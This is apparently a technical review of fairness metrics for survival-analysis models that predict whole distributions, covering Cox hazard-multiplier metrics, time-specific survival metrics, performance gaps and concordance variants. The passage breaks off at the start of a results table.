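# Fairness metrics for models that predict whole probability distributions

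## What a predicted distribution is and what fairness metrics compare

A clinical prediction model estimates how likely a patient is to have or develop some condition. Many models return one number, such as a 30% risk of dying within five years for a patient newly diagnosed with heart failure. Others return more, such as a survival curve. For another patient with the same diagnosis, the curve might start at 100% on the day of diagnosis and fall to 97% after one year, 70% after five and 35% after ten. It includes the five-year risk (100% minus 70%) but also shows the risk at every other horizon. This timing matters because a 30% five-year risk that falls mostly in the weeks after an operation calls for different plans from one that builds up slowly over the five years.

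A fairness metric measures how differently a model treats either different groups, such as men and women, or individuals who are alike in the ways that matter. Researchers designed most of these metrics for models that return one number per person. Extending them to whole probability distributions raises problems that do not arise with single numbers.

### Survival curves, hazards and censoring

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. The event need not be death: Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, gives the examples of a customer who cancels a subscription, a coma patient who wakes up and a convicted criminal who reoffends. Write T for the time until the event and x for the features of a person that go into the model. The distribution function

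F(t|x) = P(T ≤ t | X = x)

is the probability that the event has happened by time t, and the survival curve is what remains, S(t|x) = 1 − F(t|x). Anyone who wants a single predicted time can read one off the curve. The median survival time is the point where the curve crosses one half, and the mean is the area under the curve. (In practice the data may run out first. If a study followed patients for ten years and a curve still stands at 62% at the end, the median lies somewhere beyond ten years, and putting a number on it takes extrapolation.)

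The hazard describes the same distribution from a different angle. It is the instantaneous rate of the event at time t among those who have not yet had it:

h(t|x) = f(t|x) / S(t|x),

where f is the probability density, the rate at which F grows. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, 90% of people are event-free after one year and 61% after five. To get from the hazard back to the curve, add up the hazard from time zero to t, which gives the cumulative hazard H(t|x), and take S(t|x) = exp(−H(t|x)). Each of these functions determines all the others, so a model that outputs hazards has predicted a distribution just as much as one that outputs survival curves.

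Most survival datasets include people whose event was not observed, for example because the study ended or they moved away. The data show only that they were event-free up to a certain day. Statisticians call this censoring. Each person has an event time T and a censoring time C, and the data contain only the smaller of the two and which one it was. Excluding censored people would be a mistake because, as Chen points out, they may have features that make the event much less likely. The usual approach keeps them when fitting the model. A person with an observed event contributes the density f at that time, and a censored person contributes S at the censoring time, which is the probability of lasting longer than that. This assumes that, among people with the same features, the event time and the censoring time are independent.

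### The Cox model, and curves that cross

The Cox model of 1972 is perhaps the most widely used survival model. It splits the hazard into two factors:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) · exp(f(x)).

Here f(x) is no longer a density but a score that the model computes from the features. The baseline hazard h₀ is common to everyone and carries all the dependence on time. The multiplier exp(f(x)) is personal and does not change with time. This is the proportional hazards assumption, and it has a strong consequence for the curves. Adding up the hazard over time and exponentiating gives

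S(t|x) = S₀(t)^exp(f(x)),

so everyone's survival curve is the baseline curve S₀ raised to the power of the personal multiplier. If baseline survival at five years is 80%, a patient with multiplier 2 has 0.8² = 64%, and a patient with multiplier 0.5 has about 89%.

Since S₀(t) lies between 0 and 1, a larger power means a lower curve, and it means a lower curve at every time. Two Cox curves from the same model therefore never cross, and the multiplier puts everyone in one order that holds at all horizons. Given the baseline, the multiplier also determines the entire curve. If the multipliers have the same spread in two groups, then so do the curves. (The size of a difference is another matter. Multipliers of 1 and 2 are one percentage point apart in survival when the baseline stands at 99%, and 25 points apart when it stands at 50%.)

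Chen notes that the proportional hazards assumption often fails in real data, and many newer models do without it. Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe one of them, DeepHit, a neural network that assigns a probability directly to each point on a grid of times. Curves from such a model can cross. Take two invented patients, P, who faces a dangerous operation and then does fairly well, and Q, who has a slowly worsening disease:

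| Predicted survival after | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient P | 80% | 76% | 70% | 62% |
| Patient Q | 97% | 92% | 70% | 35% |

Whether P or Q is at higher risk depends on the time horizon and the summary used. P is clearly at higher risk at one year, Q is clearly at higher risk at ten years, and they tie at five. Q has the shorter median survival time, because Q's curve drops below one half before year ten and P's does not. The ranking by average years lived also changes with the horizon. If the curves run in straight lines between the points in the table, P can expect to live 3.9 of the first five years and Q 4.4, but over the first ten years P can expect slightly more than Q, 7.2 years against 7.0.

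This difficulty came up in survival analysis before anyone connected it with fairness, because the standard accuracy measures require a ranking of patients. Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer (2021), in *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures*, noted that there is "no clear method to derive a risk prediction from a distribution prediction". The most robust option they found was to sum the predicted cumulative hazard over time. Over the four times in the table, the sum is 1.33 for P and 1.52 for Q, so Q is the riskier patient. If the sum stops at year five, it is 0.85 for P and 0.47 for Q, so P is riskier. A sensible convention makes comparisons between models more honest, but the curves themselves still don't determine which patient is riskier.

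As an extreme case, suppose everyone in one group has P's curve and everyone in another has Q's. The predicted five-year risk is 30% in both groups, so a fairness metric that compares five-year risks shows no difference between them. Yet the predicted one-year risk is 20% in one group and 3% in the other.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

The fairness literature offers dozens of criteria for single scores, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that there are essentially three. Below, R is the score, A is the group, Y is the outcome, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

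Independence, also called demographic parity, requires the score R to have the same distribution in every group A (R ⊥ A). For a yes/no decision, this means equal acceptance rates, but it places no condition on who gets accepted. In an example from the chapter, a company hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The criterion holds, yet the carelessly chosen hires perform worse, which gives their group a bad track record.

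Separation requires R ⊥ A | Y, which means that among people with the same outcome, the scores have the same distribution in every group. For yes/no decisions, this means equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. Separation allows for real differences between groups in how often the outcome occurs, but it treats the recorded outcome as the measure of what people deserve, and that record may reflect injustice.

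Sufficiency (Y ⊥ A | R) means that among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group. Group calibration is slightly stronger because it also requires the score to match the outcome's frequency in each group, so 30% of the people in any group with a score of 0.3 must have the event. Ordinary training often comes close to group calibration. When Barocas and colleagues fitted a standard random forest to predict income from US census data, it was nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Imposing sufficiency may therefore change very little.

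In general, the criteria cannot all hold together. Suppose that 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones die within a year. A group-calibrated score must then average 20% among the older patients and 5% among the younger, so its distribution must differ between the groups. Whenever the outcome is related to group membership, independence and sufficiency cannot both hold. Under the same condition, separation and sufficiency cannot both hold either, as long as the score never fully determines the outcome. Independence and separation also conflict if the outcome is yes/no and the score carries any information about it, but Barocas and colleagues note that this last result no longer holds when the outcome can take more than two values. An event time can take many values, so not every impossibility result from yes/no prediction carries over to survival.

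### Comparing predictions and comparing performance

Checking independence requires only the scores and the group labels, while checking separation or sufficiency also requires outcomes. Likewise, some of the metrics that people use in practice require outcomes and others don't.

A prediction-based metric uses the predictions together with group membership or features, and never scores a prediction against what happened. The difference in average predicted risk between men and women is one example. So is a metric of individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar predictions, which needs a measure of how similar two people are. A performance gap, by contrast, is a difference in how well the model does. Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*, write it as

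F_L = |L_A − L_D|,

where L is any measure of predictive performance and the subscripts stand for the advantaged and the disadvantaged group. L might be the concordance index, roughly the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk has the event first. If that share is 0.78 in one group and 0.70 in the other, the gap is 0.08.

Researchers do not agree on which fairness metrics to use. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a literature review for The Lancet Digital Health, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 metrics in 42 publications and called the landscape fragmented. Of the 63, 48 depend on performance and 15 do not. The reviewers say the choice between the two kinds depends on whether one trusts the recorded outcomes. Comparing performance makes sense if the outcomes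 fairly represent the population. If they reflect past inequities, such as unequal access to care, a model can match them equally well in every group and pass those inequities on. The review cites a case that Obermeyer and colleagues exposed in 2019. A US model that predicted patients' health needs was built on health-care costs, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients because the costs did not account for unequal access to care. An auditor who scored that model against costs could have missed the problem.

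Hu and Chen object to prediction-based metrics, using age as the sensitive attribute. A metric that rewards similar predictions for old and young patients makes little sense for most health problems, because age predicts the outcome, so they prefer a model that is similarly accurate for both. Matos and colleagues add that even a perfectly accurate model may never reach parity if the condition is more common in one group. A difference in predictions is therefore not by itself evidence of unfairness. A model that assigns everybody the same survival curve satisfies independence exactly but is useless. Performance gaps can also miss differences between groups. If a model overstates risk by ten points in one group and understates it by ten in another, both groups have the same average absolute calibration error, so the gap is zero.

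In survival analysis, prediction-based metrics have a practical advantage when some outcomes are censored. Scoring a prediction requires an outcome, which is missing for censored patients. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the predicted survival probability and what happened, and its usual survival version makes up for missing outcomes by reweighting the patients who remain. In its simple form, as Chen explains, this version assumes that censoring does not depend on a person's features. If one group tends to drop out of follow-up earlier than another, that assumption fails, and part of a measured gap between groups may come from the dropout. A prediction-based metric needs no outcomes, so it avoids this reweighting, and a hospital could compute one for patients who arrived this morning. Censoring can still affect the metric, because the model learned from censored data.

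### Two meanings of "distribution"

In this literature, "distribution" can mean either the spread of single scores across a group or the possible outcomes for one person, and the two are easy to mix up. Barocas and colleagues use published Federal Reserve data to plot credit scores for 174,047 people in the United States, each with one score between 0 and 100. A cumulative curve for each racial group shows what share of the group scores below any given value, and the curves differ a lot between groups. Each curve describes a whole group, though it looks much like the distribution function that survival analysis uses to describe one person's possible outcomes.

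The two meanings of "distribution" also share mathematical tools. One metric in the review by Matos and colleagues uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The metric compares the spread of predicted probabilities across patients, each of whom has a single probability rather than a curve. When a model predicts a curve for each patient, each group has a spread of curves. Two groups can have the same average curve but quite different mixes of individual curves.

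Predicted distributions need no separate theory when the outcome is yes/no. If the probability of "yes" is 0.3, the probability of "no" must be 0.7, so a metric that compares risk scores already compares everything the model predicts. A distribution over three possible outcomes takes two numbers to specify, one over a grid of 100 possible event times takes 99, and one in continuous time takes a function. Under proportional hazards, a single number per person is again enough to distinguish the predicted curves, which is why metrics for Cox models could appear first.

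Sonabend and colleagues stress that a survival prediction "is a distribution and not a single value", and they write that prediction-based metrics still need to be extended to such predictions. These metrics would have to measure, from predictions and group membership or features alone, whether a model treats groups or similar people differently when it assigns each person a whole distribution. Any single-number summary, such as the five-year risk or the median, can miss a difference that another summary would show, and in general no single number can rank the distributions.

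## 2020 to 2022: metrics for hazard scores and for survival at chosen times

Researchers devised the first fairness metrics for survival models with a waiting list in mind. Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, includes state programs that pay for care at home so that older and disabled people can stay out of nursing homes. Places are scarce, and the traditional rule gives the next one to whoever has waited longest. On October 1, 2019, Maryland's health department introduced an AI system that instead orders the list by the predicted time until each person enters a nursing home. In *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models*, Keya, Islam and colleagues (2020) wanted to make such an ordering fair. They knew of no fairness definitions for survival models, so they adapted three from the general fairness literature.

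### Metrics on the hazard multiplier

Write m(x) = exp(f(x)) for the personal multiplier in the Cox model. Keya and colleagues leave out the baseline hazard, since everyone shares it, and compute all three metrics from m. Their individual metric goes through every pair of people:

F_I = Σ_{i<j} max(0, |m(x_i) − m(x_j)| − D(x_i, x_j)).

D is a distance between two people's features, such as Euclidean distance. A pair adds to the total only if their multipliers differ by more than D, so people with similar features must get similar multipliers. The metric uses group membership only if it is one of the features.

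The group metric compares averages:

F_G = max_g |mean of m in group g − mean of m over everyone|.

With two equally large groups, this is half the difference between the group averages. (If one group makes up only 10% of the people, it is 90% of the difference, so the same difference scores higher when one group is small.)

The intersectional metric compares subgroups, such as women over 65 and men up to 65:

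F_∩ = max_{s,s′} |log(mean of m in subgroup s) − log(mean of m in subgroup s′)|.

A value of 0.69 means that the highest subgroup average is twice the lowest. A low value also limits the ratio between the averages of larger groups. The average for all women lies between the averages of the subgroups of women, so the ratio between women and men cannot exceed the ratio between the highest and lowest subgroups.

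The Medicaid data are not public, so Keya and colleagues ran their experiments on two substitutes. The COMPAS data cover 10,314 offenders, 27% of whom reoffended during the study. The FLC data come from a study of a blood test in 7,874 people, 28% of whom died. On each dataset they trained an ordinary Cox model and three more with one of the metrics added to the training objective as a penalty. They set the weight of the penalty to get the best fairness score on a development set while giving up at most 5% of the concordance index. The results on held-out people were as follows, with race as the group for F_G in COMPAS and age (up to 65, over 65) in FLC:

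| Penalty | COMPAS: concordance | F_G | F_∩ | FLC: concordance | F_G | F_∩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.420 | 1.082 | 0.803 | 3.003 | 2.833 |
| Individual | 0.634 | 0.200 | 0.729 | 0.790 | 0.147 | 0.376 |
| Group | 0.658 | 0.077 | 0.242 | 0.777 | 0.288 | 0.747 |
| Intersectional | 0.645 | 0.042 | 0.107 | 0.789 | 0.396 | 0.661 |

The penalties appear to improve fairness with little loss of accuracy. On COMPAS, the group penalty reduced F_G by about 80% and concordance by less than 0.01. On FLC, the highest subgroup average was 17 times the lowest without a penalty and about 1.5 times the lowest with the individual penalty.

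Oddly, the individual penalty also gave a better group score on FLC than the group penalty did. Keya and colleagues presume that fairness between individuals is a harder requirement, and that meeting it also produces fairness between groups. A less favorable possibility is that the penalty mostly pushed everyone's multiplier toward the same value.

### What a low score can hide

Hu and Chen (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*, pointed out how easy it is to improve these fairness scores. Suppose a trained linear Cox model gives everyone in one group a hazard multiplier of 1 and everyone in an equally large group a multiplier of 4. Halving all the model's coefficients changes the multipliers to 1 and 2. F_G drops from 1.5 to 0.5, and in this example F_∩ halves. The order of the multipliers doesn't change, so neither does the concordance index, which depends only on that order.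 A waiting list ranked by the multipliers would also stay the same, even though the fairness scores improve.

The FLC results fit this pattern. Under the individual penalty, F_G fell by 95% while concordance hardly changed. The log partial likelihood, which does depend on the size of the multipliers, worsened from −6.37 to −6.92, but the Brier score improved from 0.224 to 0.191. Keya and colleagues attributed that improvement to less overfitting, which is a bit surprising for a model with six features and about 5,000 people to learn from. They did not report who would be at the top of the list under each model, which would have been the most useful information for Maryland.

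F_G can change even when no prediction does. Doubling every multiplier and halving the baseline hazard leaves each person's hazard the same but doubles F_G. (F_∩ stays the same because it is a ratio.) A linear Cox model has no constant term, so its scale is fixed as long as the features keep the same coding. Nothing fixes the scale when a neural network computes f(x), as in the Cox model DeepSurv. For DeepSurv on the FLC data without a penalty, Keya, Islam and colleagues report an F_G of 0.03 in *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Survival Models*, the extended version of 2021. Hu and Chen report 4.66 for the same kind of model, dataset and age groups. The two papers' values of F_∩ are close, at 2.5 and 2.9. Across Hu and Chen's ten runs, the standard deviation was 1.9 for F_G and 0.05 for F_∩. A difference in scale is the most likely explanation.

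Training with the penalty can then make the predicted probabilities much less accurate. When Keya and colleagues added the group penalty to DeepSurv on FLC, F_G fell to 0.0009 and concordance barely changed, but the Brier score rose from 0.22 to 0.74, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for everyone would score. The individual metric, F_I, also depends on a choice of units, here those of the distance D. The ordinary Cox model for COMPAS has the same concordance and the same F_G in both versions of the paper, but its F_I is 0.10 in one and 0.46 in the other. The later version multiplies the distance by 0.01.

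Two groups can differ in average predicted survival even when F_G is exactly zero, a score that rescaling all the multipliers cannot change, because F_G compares only average multipliers. Suppose every multiplier in group A is 1, while in group B half the people have 0.2 and the other half 1.8. Both groups average 1, so F_G is 0. If baseline survival at five years is 60%, everyone in A has a predicted five-year survival of 60%. In B, half the people have 0.6^0.2 = 90% and the other half 0.6^1.8 = 40%, which averages about 65%. Lowering a multiplier from 1 to 0.2 adds 30 points of survival, while raising it from 1 to 1.8 removes only 20, so a group with the same average multiplier but more spread has higher average predicted survival.

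On a waiting list, the consequences can be much larger than five points. If the groups are the same size and there are places for a quarter of the people, ranking by multiplier gives every place to group B.

Comparing the groups' full distributions of multipliers is enough to detect this. In a Cox model with a shared baseline, groups with the same distribution of multipliers also have the same distribution of survival curves, so they match at every time and in every summary. The converse also holds, because different multipliers give different curves as soon as S₀ falls below 1. A metric that compares these distributions can therefore detect any difference between the groups' distributions of curves, even though it uses only one number per person. One such metric is the Wasserstein distance, which is 0.8 in the example because everyone in B has a multiplier 0.8 away from the value shared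 by everyone in A.

Comparing hazard multipliers between groups relies on a shared baseline. Analysts sometimes fit a separate baseline hazard for each group, and then people with equal multipliers can have quite different survival curves. If baseline survival at five years is 60% in one group and 80% in the other, two people with a multiplier of 1, one from each group, have predicted five-year survival 20 percentage points apart. Many newer models also have no multiplier to compare.

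### Survival at chosen times

That last problem was the starting point for Rahman and Purushotham (2022), in *Fair and Interpretable Models for Survival Analysis*. Their solution was to replace the multiplier with the predicted survival probability at a time t, which any survival model can supply:

F_I(t) = Σ_{i<j} max(0, |S(t|x_i) − S(t|x_j)| − α·D(x_i, x_j)),

F_G(t) = max_g |mean of S(t|x) in group g − mean of S(t|x) over everyone|.

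The factor α puts the distance on the same scale as the probabilities. A survival probability has a fixed scale, so doubling the multipliers and halving the baseline no longer changes the metric. In the example with groups A and B, F_G(5) is about 0.025 (half of the five percentage points), whereas the metric on multipliers was 0.

Rahman and Purushotham were also worried about censoring, which can be more common in some demographic groups than in others and can make survival look better than it is. They added two metrics that compare censored people with people whose event is on record. For individuals, the metric is

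F_CI(t) = 1/(N_c·N_u) · Σ max(0, |S(t|x_i) − S(t|x_j)| − α·D(x_i, x_j)),

where i runs over the N_c censored people and j over the N_u uncensored ones, and the sum includes a pair only if i's censoring time is no later than j's event time. The group version, F_CG(t), is the same sum restricted to pairs in which both people belong to the same group.

These two formulas use outcome data only to choose pairs, not to check predictions against what happened. Censoring status determines who is i and who is j, and the observed times determine which pairs count. If i dropped out before j's event, it is unknown which of them had the event first, so there is no observed reason to predict very different survival. If i was still under observation at j's event, j is known to have had the event first. Because choosing pairs requires follow-up data, the formulas can't be computed for people who have just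 joined a list. Despite its name, F_CG doesn't compare one group with another. It can be 0 even when predicted survival is 90% for everyone in one group and 50% for everyone in another.

To use these metrics as penalties, Rahman and Purushotham trained neural networks on pseudo-values, which stand in for each person's survival status and exist for censored people too. A pseudo-value measures how much the estimated survival curve for the whole dataset changes without that person. On their version of the FLC data, an ordinary Cox model had an F_G for age of 0.209 and a concordance index of 0.785, compared with 0.122 and 0.773 for a network with the individual penalty. Another version, which reweights people to correct for censoring that depends on their features, lowered F_G to 0.090, but its Brier score of 0.462 was much worse than the Cox model's 0.149 and, again, much worse than a forecast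 of 50% for everyone.

When Rahman and Purushotham retrained the penalized Cox models of Keya and colleagues, the same tables show that these models scored almost the same as ordinary Cox models, with an F_G for age of 0.208 on FLC. This may be because Rahman and Purushotham used a penalty weight of 0.1 for all models, while Keya and colleagues had used weights between 0.4 and 25 in their first paper.

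Their most informative experiment manipulated the censoring. They took 2,000 breast cancer patients with a recorded death, 500 from each of four racial and ethnic groups, for whom a standard network predicted similar average survival curves. They then made 250 of the White patients censored by changing their event status and shortening their recorded times. After this change, the network predicted higher survival for White patients. For the penalized Cox model, F_G for race rose from 0.056 to 0.149. Only the records had changed, so the difference in predictions revealed a real defect in the data. The two reweighted networks lowered F_G to 0.020 and 0.015, although the one with 0.015 had a concordance index of 0.536, and guessing gives 0.5. The penalty would have pulled the curves together in the same way if the difference in survival had been genuine.

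### Which times?

The formulas leave t open, and the answer can depend heavily on it. This is true even in a Cox model. In the example above, change the higher multiplier in group B from 1.8 to 2.38. Average five-year survival is now 60% in both groups, so F_G(5) is 0. At the time when baseline survival has fallen to 30%, the averages are 30% in A and 42% in B. (Agreement at every time would be enough in this setting. As a function of the cumulative baseline hazard, the average survival curve is the Laplace transform of the multipliers, and two different spreads of multipliers cannot have the same one. This assumes a shared baseline that falls continuously.)

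Rahman and Purushotham average their individual and censoring penalties over a preset list of times. To illustrate what their models learned, they plot results at three times, the quartiles of the survival times in the training data. The term "survival times" is ambiguous here, because the quartiles apparently include the follow-up times of censored patients. In the SUPPORT dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, the median in the plots is 225 days, but the median time to a recorded death was 58 days.

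Averaging over three times still leaves a result that depends on which times are chosen. Suppose again that everyone in one group has patient P's curve, with its early risk, and everyone in the other has patient Q's. Predicted survival differs by 17 points at one year, 16 at two, 0 at five and 27 at ten. If the curves are straight between those times, the average difference over years 4, 5 and 6 is 3.6 points. The same predictions give an average difference of 20 points over years 1, 2 and 10. An average also does not show when a difference occurs. A difference of 17 points at one time and none at two others gives the same result as a steady difference of 5.7 points.

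Agreement at three times also doesn't guarantee agreement in between. Survival curves never rise, so if two average curves agree at 90% at one time and 60% at the next, they can differ by almost 30 percentage points in between. A finer grid of times reduces the possible gap, but someone still has to decide where the grid ends and how much an early difference should count relative to a late one.

### Outcomes, age and smoothness

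Hu and Chen's main objection is that a metric that doesn't use outcomes cannot distinguish an unfounded difference from an accurate one. This applies whether the metric uses multipliers or survival probabilities. The FLC experiment shows why Hu and Chen chose age as their example. The study enrolled people aged 50 and over, and the predicted event is death. A model gets an excellent fairness score if it puts the average hazard of the highest subgroup by age and sex at only 1.5 times that of the lowest, but such a small ratio is hard to reconcile with how mortality rises with age.

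The censoring metrics of Rahman and Purushotham only partly address this objection. They use the observed times, but a model that is wrong by 40 points for both people in a pair still scores zero on that pair.

Another criticism concerns the individual metric. As Hu and Chen show, F_I is zero exactly when

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ γ·‖x − x′‖

for every pair of people in the test set, where γ is the factor that scales the distance. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It says that the prediction changes smoothly with the features. Smoothness and fairness are different things. Two patients may be alike except for one blood value that signals grave danger, and the metric counts a large difference between their predictions as unfair. Meanwhile, a model whose predicted need falls gradually with neighborhood income could pass, even if income has nothing to do with need. A lot depends on choosing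 a distance that reflects which differences ought to matter, and a Euclidean distance over all available features does not do that.

The values used in practice make this worse. Hu and Chen's experiments set γ to 0.01, so the multipliers of two people who are three units apart can differ by up to 0.03 without increasing the metric. Rahman and Purushotham also set α to 0.01 and suggest a cosine distance, which is at most 2, so the metric allows a difference of at most two percentage points in predicted survival between any two people, however different they are. With so little allowance, F_I mostly measures how much predictions vary between people, and the easiest way to reduce it is to predict nearly the same for everyone.

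A metric that needs only predictions is still useful when outcomes are missing or hard to interpret, and the Maryland list has both problems. An auditor who wants to check the list before it goes into use has predictions and group labels but no outcomes. It may be years before enough people have entered nursing homes to compare accuracy between groups, and by then the list will already have been used to decide who gets help. Even waiting may not solve the problem, because people at the top of the list receive care at home that is supposed to keep them out of nursing homes, so their later outcomes don't show what would have happened without it. Keya and colleagues designed the individual metric with this in mind and suggest computing it for the people who are waiting.

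This is a better argument for measuring differences in predictions than for forcing them to zero. If average predicted need differs between Black and white applicants, an auditor can examine which features produce the difference and whether they belong in the model. One group may be older, or the model may rely on past use of health care, which poor access can reduce. The metric alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but it can alert an auditor to investigate before any places are allocated.

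### Use in 2025 and 2026

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use these metrics. In *Fair Federated Survival Analysis* (Rahman and Purushotham, 2025), several hospitals jointly train a survival model without sharing patient data. A central server combines the hospitals' models and gives more weight to those with a higher concordance index. Rahman and Purushotham note that the server could instead weight them by individual fairness, or by the average of individual, group and intersectional fairness. The training follows Hu and Chen's approach, which minimizes the error for the worst-served part of the population and needs no group labels. That error depends on patients' outcomes, which the fairness metrics don't use.

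Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, use the group metric on survival probabilities. They take a weighted average of an existing model's survival curves and a simpler model's, choosing the weights to reduce the difference between groups while staying close to the original predictions. Such an average is always a valid survival curve, whereas adding a correction to a curve can produce an invalid one. Their survival experiments cover 481 heart attack patients and 1,129 employees who might leave their jobs, grouped by gender. The existing model is a random survival forest, which does not assume proportional hazards, so it has no multiplier to apply the 2020 metrics to.

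Zhao and Ng integrate F_G(t) from zero to the end of follow-up instead of picking a few times, and they refine the integration grid until the result stabilizes. This makes the result much steadier. For the groups with P's and Q's curves, the average difference is 9.8 points over the first five years and 11.7 over ten, whereas three hand-picked times could give anything from 3.6 to 20. The metric still compares only average curves, so at five years it does not distinguish a group split evenly between 90% and 40% survival from one in which everyone has 65%.

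## 2022: what performance gaps reveal, and the problem they left open

Survival researchers already had many ways to score a model against outcomes. In 2022, Sonabend and colleagues asked whether gaps between groups in these scores could reveal unfairness. They tested this by deliberately damaging one group's data and checking which gaps grew.

### Eight measures in three families

Concordance measures check whether the model puts patients in the right order. Harrell's C is the usual concordance index:

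C_H = Σ_{i≠j} Δ_i · 1(O_i < O_j, r_i > r_j) / Σ_{i≠j} Δ_i · 1(O_i < O_j).

O is the time of the event or of censoring, whichever came first, and r is the predicted risk. Δ is 1 for a patient with a recorded event and 0 for a censored one, and 1(·) is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the shorter of two times is a censoring time, nobody knows which patient had the event first, so the pair is not counted. Uno's C is a version that reweights the pairs to correct for censoring.

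Calibration measures check whether predicted probabilities match what happened. Van Houwelingen's alpha divides the number of recorded events by the number the model expected:

α = Σ Δ_i / Σ H(O_i|x_i),

where H is the cumulative hazard. A value of 1.2 means 20% more events than predicted. D-calibration uses the curves in more detail. It reads off each patient's predicted survival probability at the time of the event, and if the curves are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

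Scoring rules reward good ordering and good calibration together. The integrated Brier score for one patient is

L = Δ · ∫ (1(O ≤ τ) − F(τ|x))² dτ / G(O),

where G(O) is the estimated probability of staying uncensored until time O. Dividing by G gives more weight to patients with late events, who stand in for the censored ones. The other three scoring rules were an integrated logarithmic score and two scores based on the likelihood of the recorded time. Sonabend and colleagues expressed all four as an improvement over the Kaplan–Meier curve, a single curve for everyone that ignores the features.

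### Planting bias in 29 datasets

They took 29 published survival datasets, the smaller ones with fewer than 200 people, and split each at random into two halves. One half stayed as it was. In the other half, the "disadvantaged" one, they picked between 0 and 90% of the records and damaged them in one of two ways. Permutation shuffled the features among the chosen records, which imitates poor data quality. Undersampling deleted the chosen records, which imitates a group that is missing from the data. They then fitted a random survival forest to each half, scored it by three-fold cross-validation and took the absolute difference between the two scores. The values below are averages over ten repetitions and all the datasets:

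| Gap between the halves | Permuted: 0% | 90% | Undersampled: 0% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's C | 0.034 | 0.138 | 0.032 | 0.116 |
| Uno's C | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.040 | 0.116 |
| Integrated Brier score | 0.054 | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.117 |
| Integrated log score | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| Reweighted log-likelihood | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.086 |
| Right-censored log-likelihood | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.101 |
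| Van Houwelingen's alpha | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.270 |
| D-calibration | 2.679 | 3.005 | 2.853 | 3.811 |

The two concordance measures and two integrated scoring rules detected the damage from both undersampling and permutation. The two likelihood scores responded clearly only to undersampling. Alpha's response to permutation was statistically significant but tiny, and D-calibration showed no significant slope under either method.

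Sonabend and colleagues suggest that the result for D-calibration may reflect a complex relationship between calibration and fairness, but for permutation the explanation may be simpler. A model that finds no pattern in the shuffled features will give everyone roughly the average curve, which is well calibrated because shuffling the features doesn't change the event times. The model does lose the ability to tell patients apart, which concordance measures. With 90% of the records shuffled, the ordering in that half is close to random, so the gap in C is probably about as large as it can get.

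In the 0% columns, where there is no damage, the two halves differ only by chance, yet the average gap in Harrell's C is still 0.034. A gap of that size between two real groups of similar size is therefore weak evidence that the model performs differently for them.

Chance could also explain part of the undersampling result. Deleting 90% of the records leaves few patients to test on, and the absolute difference between two noisy numbers grows with the noise. If the variance of C is inversely proportional to the number of patients, noise alone would raise the gap from 0.032 to about 0.075, half of the observed increase. The gap also grew little at first, reaching only 0.040 when half of the group's records were missing.

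A bigger limitation, described in the appendix, is that each half had its own model. Sonabend and colleagues chose this design so that the damaged records would not worsen predictions for the untouched half. In a hospital, one model usually serves everyone, so bad data from one group can affect predictions for the other, and a small group may get predictions that mostly reflect a larger group's patterns. The experiment doesn't test either effect, and it doesn't rank patients from one half against patients from the other, as a waiting list would.

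### Concordance within and across groups

"The concordance of a group" can mean several things, and it matters whether the definition includes comparisons between patients from different groups. Suppose two patients in group A have the event after one and three years, and two in group B after two and four years. A model gives the A patients risks of 0.9 and 0.8, and the B patients 0.4 and 0.3. It orders the patients correctly within each group, so both groups have a concordance of 1.0 and the gap is zero. But it ranks the B patient with an event at two years below the A patient with an event at three. If a program has two places and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted risk, both go to group A.

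Do, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization*, illustrate the same problem with a plot of a model that underestimates risk for everyone in one group. Concordance is 1.0 within both groups. They therefore add a pooled version, which pairs each group member who has an event with everyone, from any group, whose time is later. The pooled values are 0.93 and 0.64. (For the four patients above, they are 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B.)

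The pooled version can also hide a gap between groups. In a second plot, the model ranks the members of a large group well and those of a small group badly, with concordance of 0.95 and 0.53 within the groups. Because most comparisons for the small group are with members of the large one, the pooled values are 0.89 and 0.82, and the gap shrinks from 0.42 to 0.07. Do and colleagues recommend reporting both versions.

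The gaps measured on real data were small. For an ordinary neural Cox model, the gap between men and women in the Framingham heart data was 4.8 percentage points within groups and 1.7 pooled. Adding the individual fairness penalty of Keya and colleagues cut the within-group gap by 16% but doubled the pooled gap.

*Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship* (Zhang and Weiss, 2022) defines a related metric, concordance imparity, as the largest difference between groups in the share of pairs that the model orders correctly. Do and colleagues say it is the same as their pooled gap, while the 2026 paper on xCI discussed below treats it as a gap within groups. Neither description quite matches the published algorithm, which scores each group on all comparable pairs that include at least one of its members, regardless of which patient had the event first. A pair with one patient from each group therefore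 counts toward both groups' scores. For the four patients above, both groups score 5/6 and the imparity is zero, even though the model favors A.

Zhang and Weiss did run one of the few comparisons between prediction-based penalties and a performance gap. They trained Cox models with the individual and group penalties of Keya and colleagues and measured the imparity in percentage points:

| Dataset and groups | No penalty | Individual penalty | Group penalty |
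|---|---|---|---|
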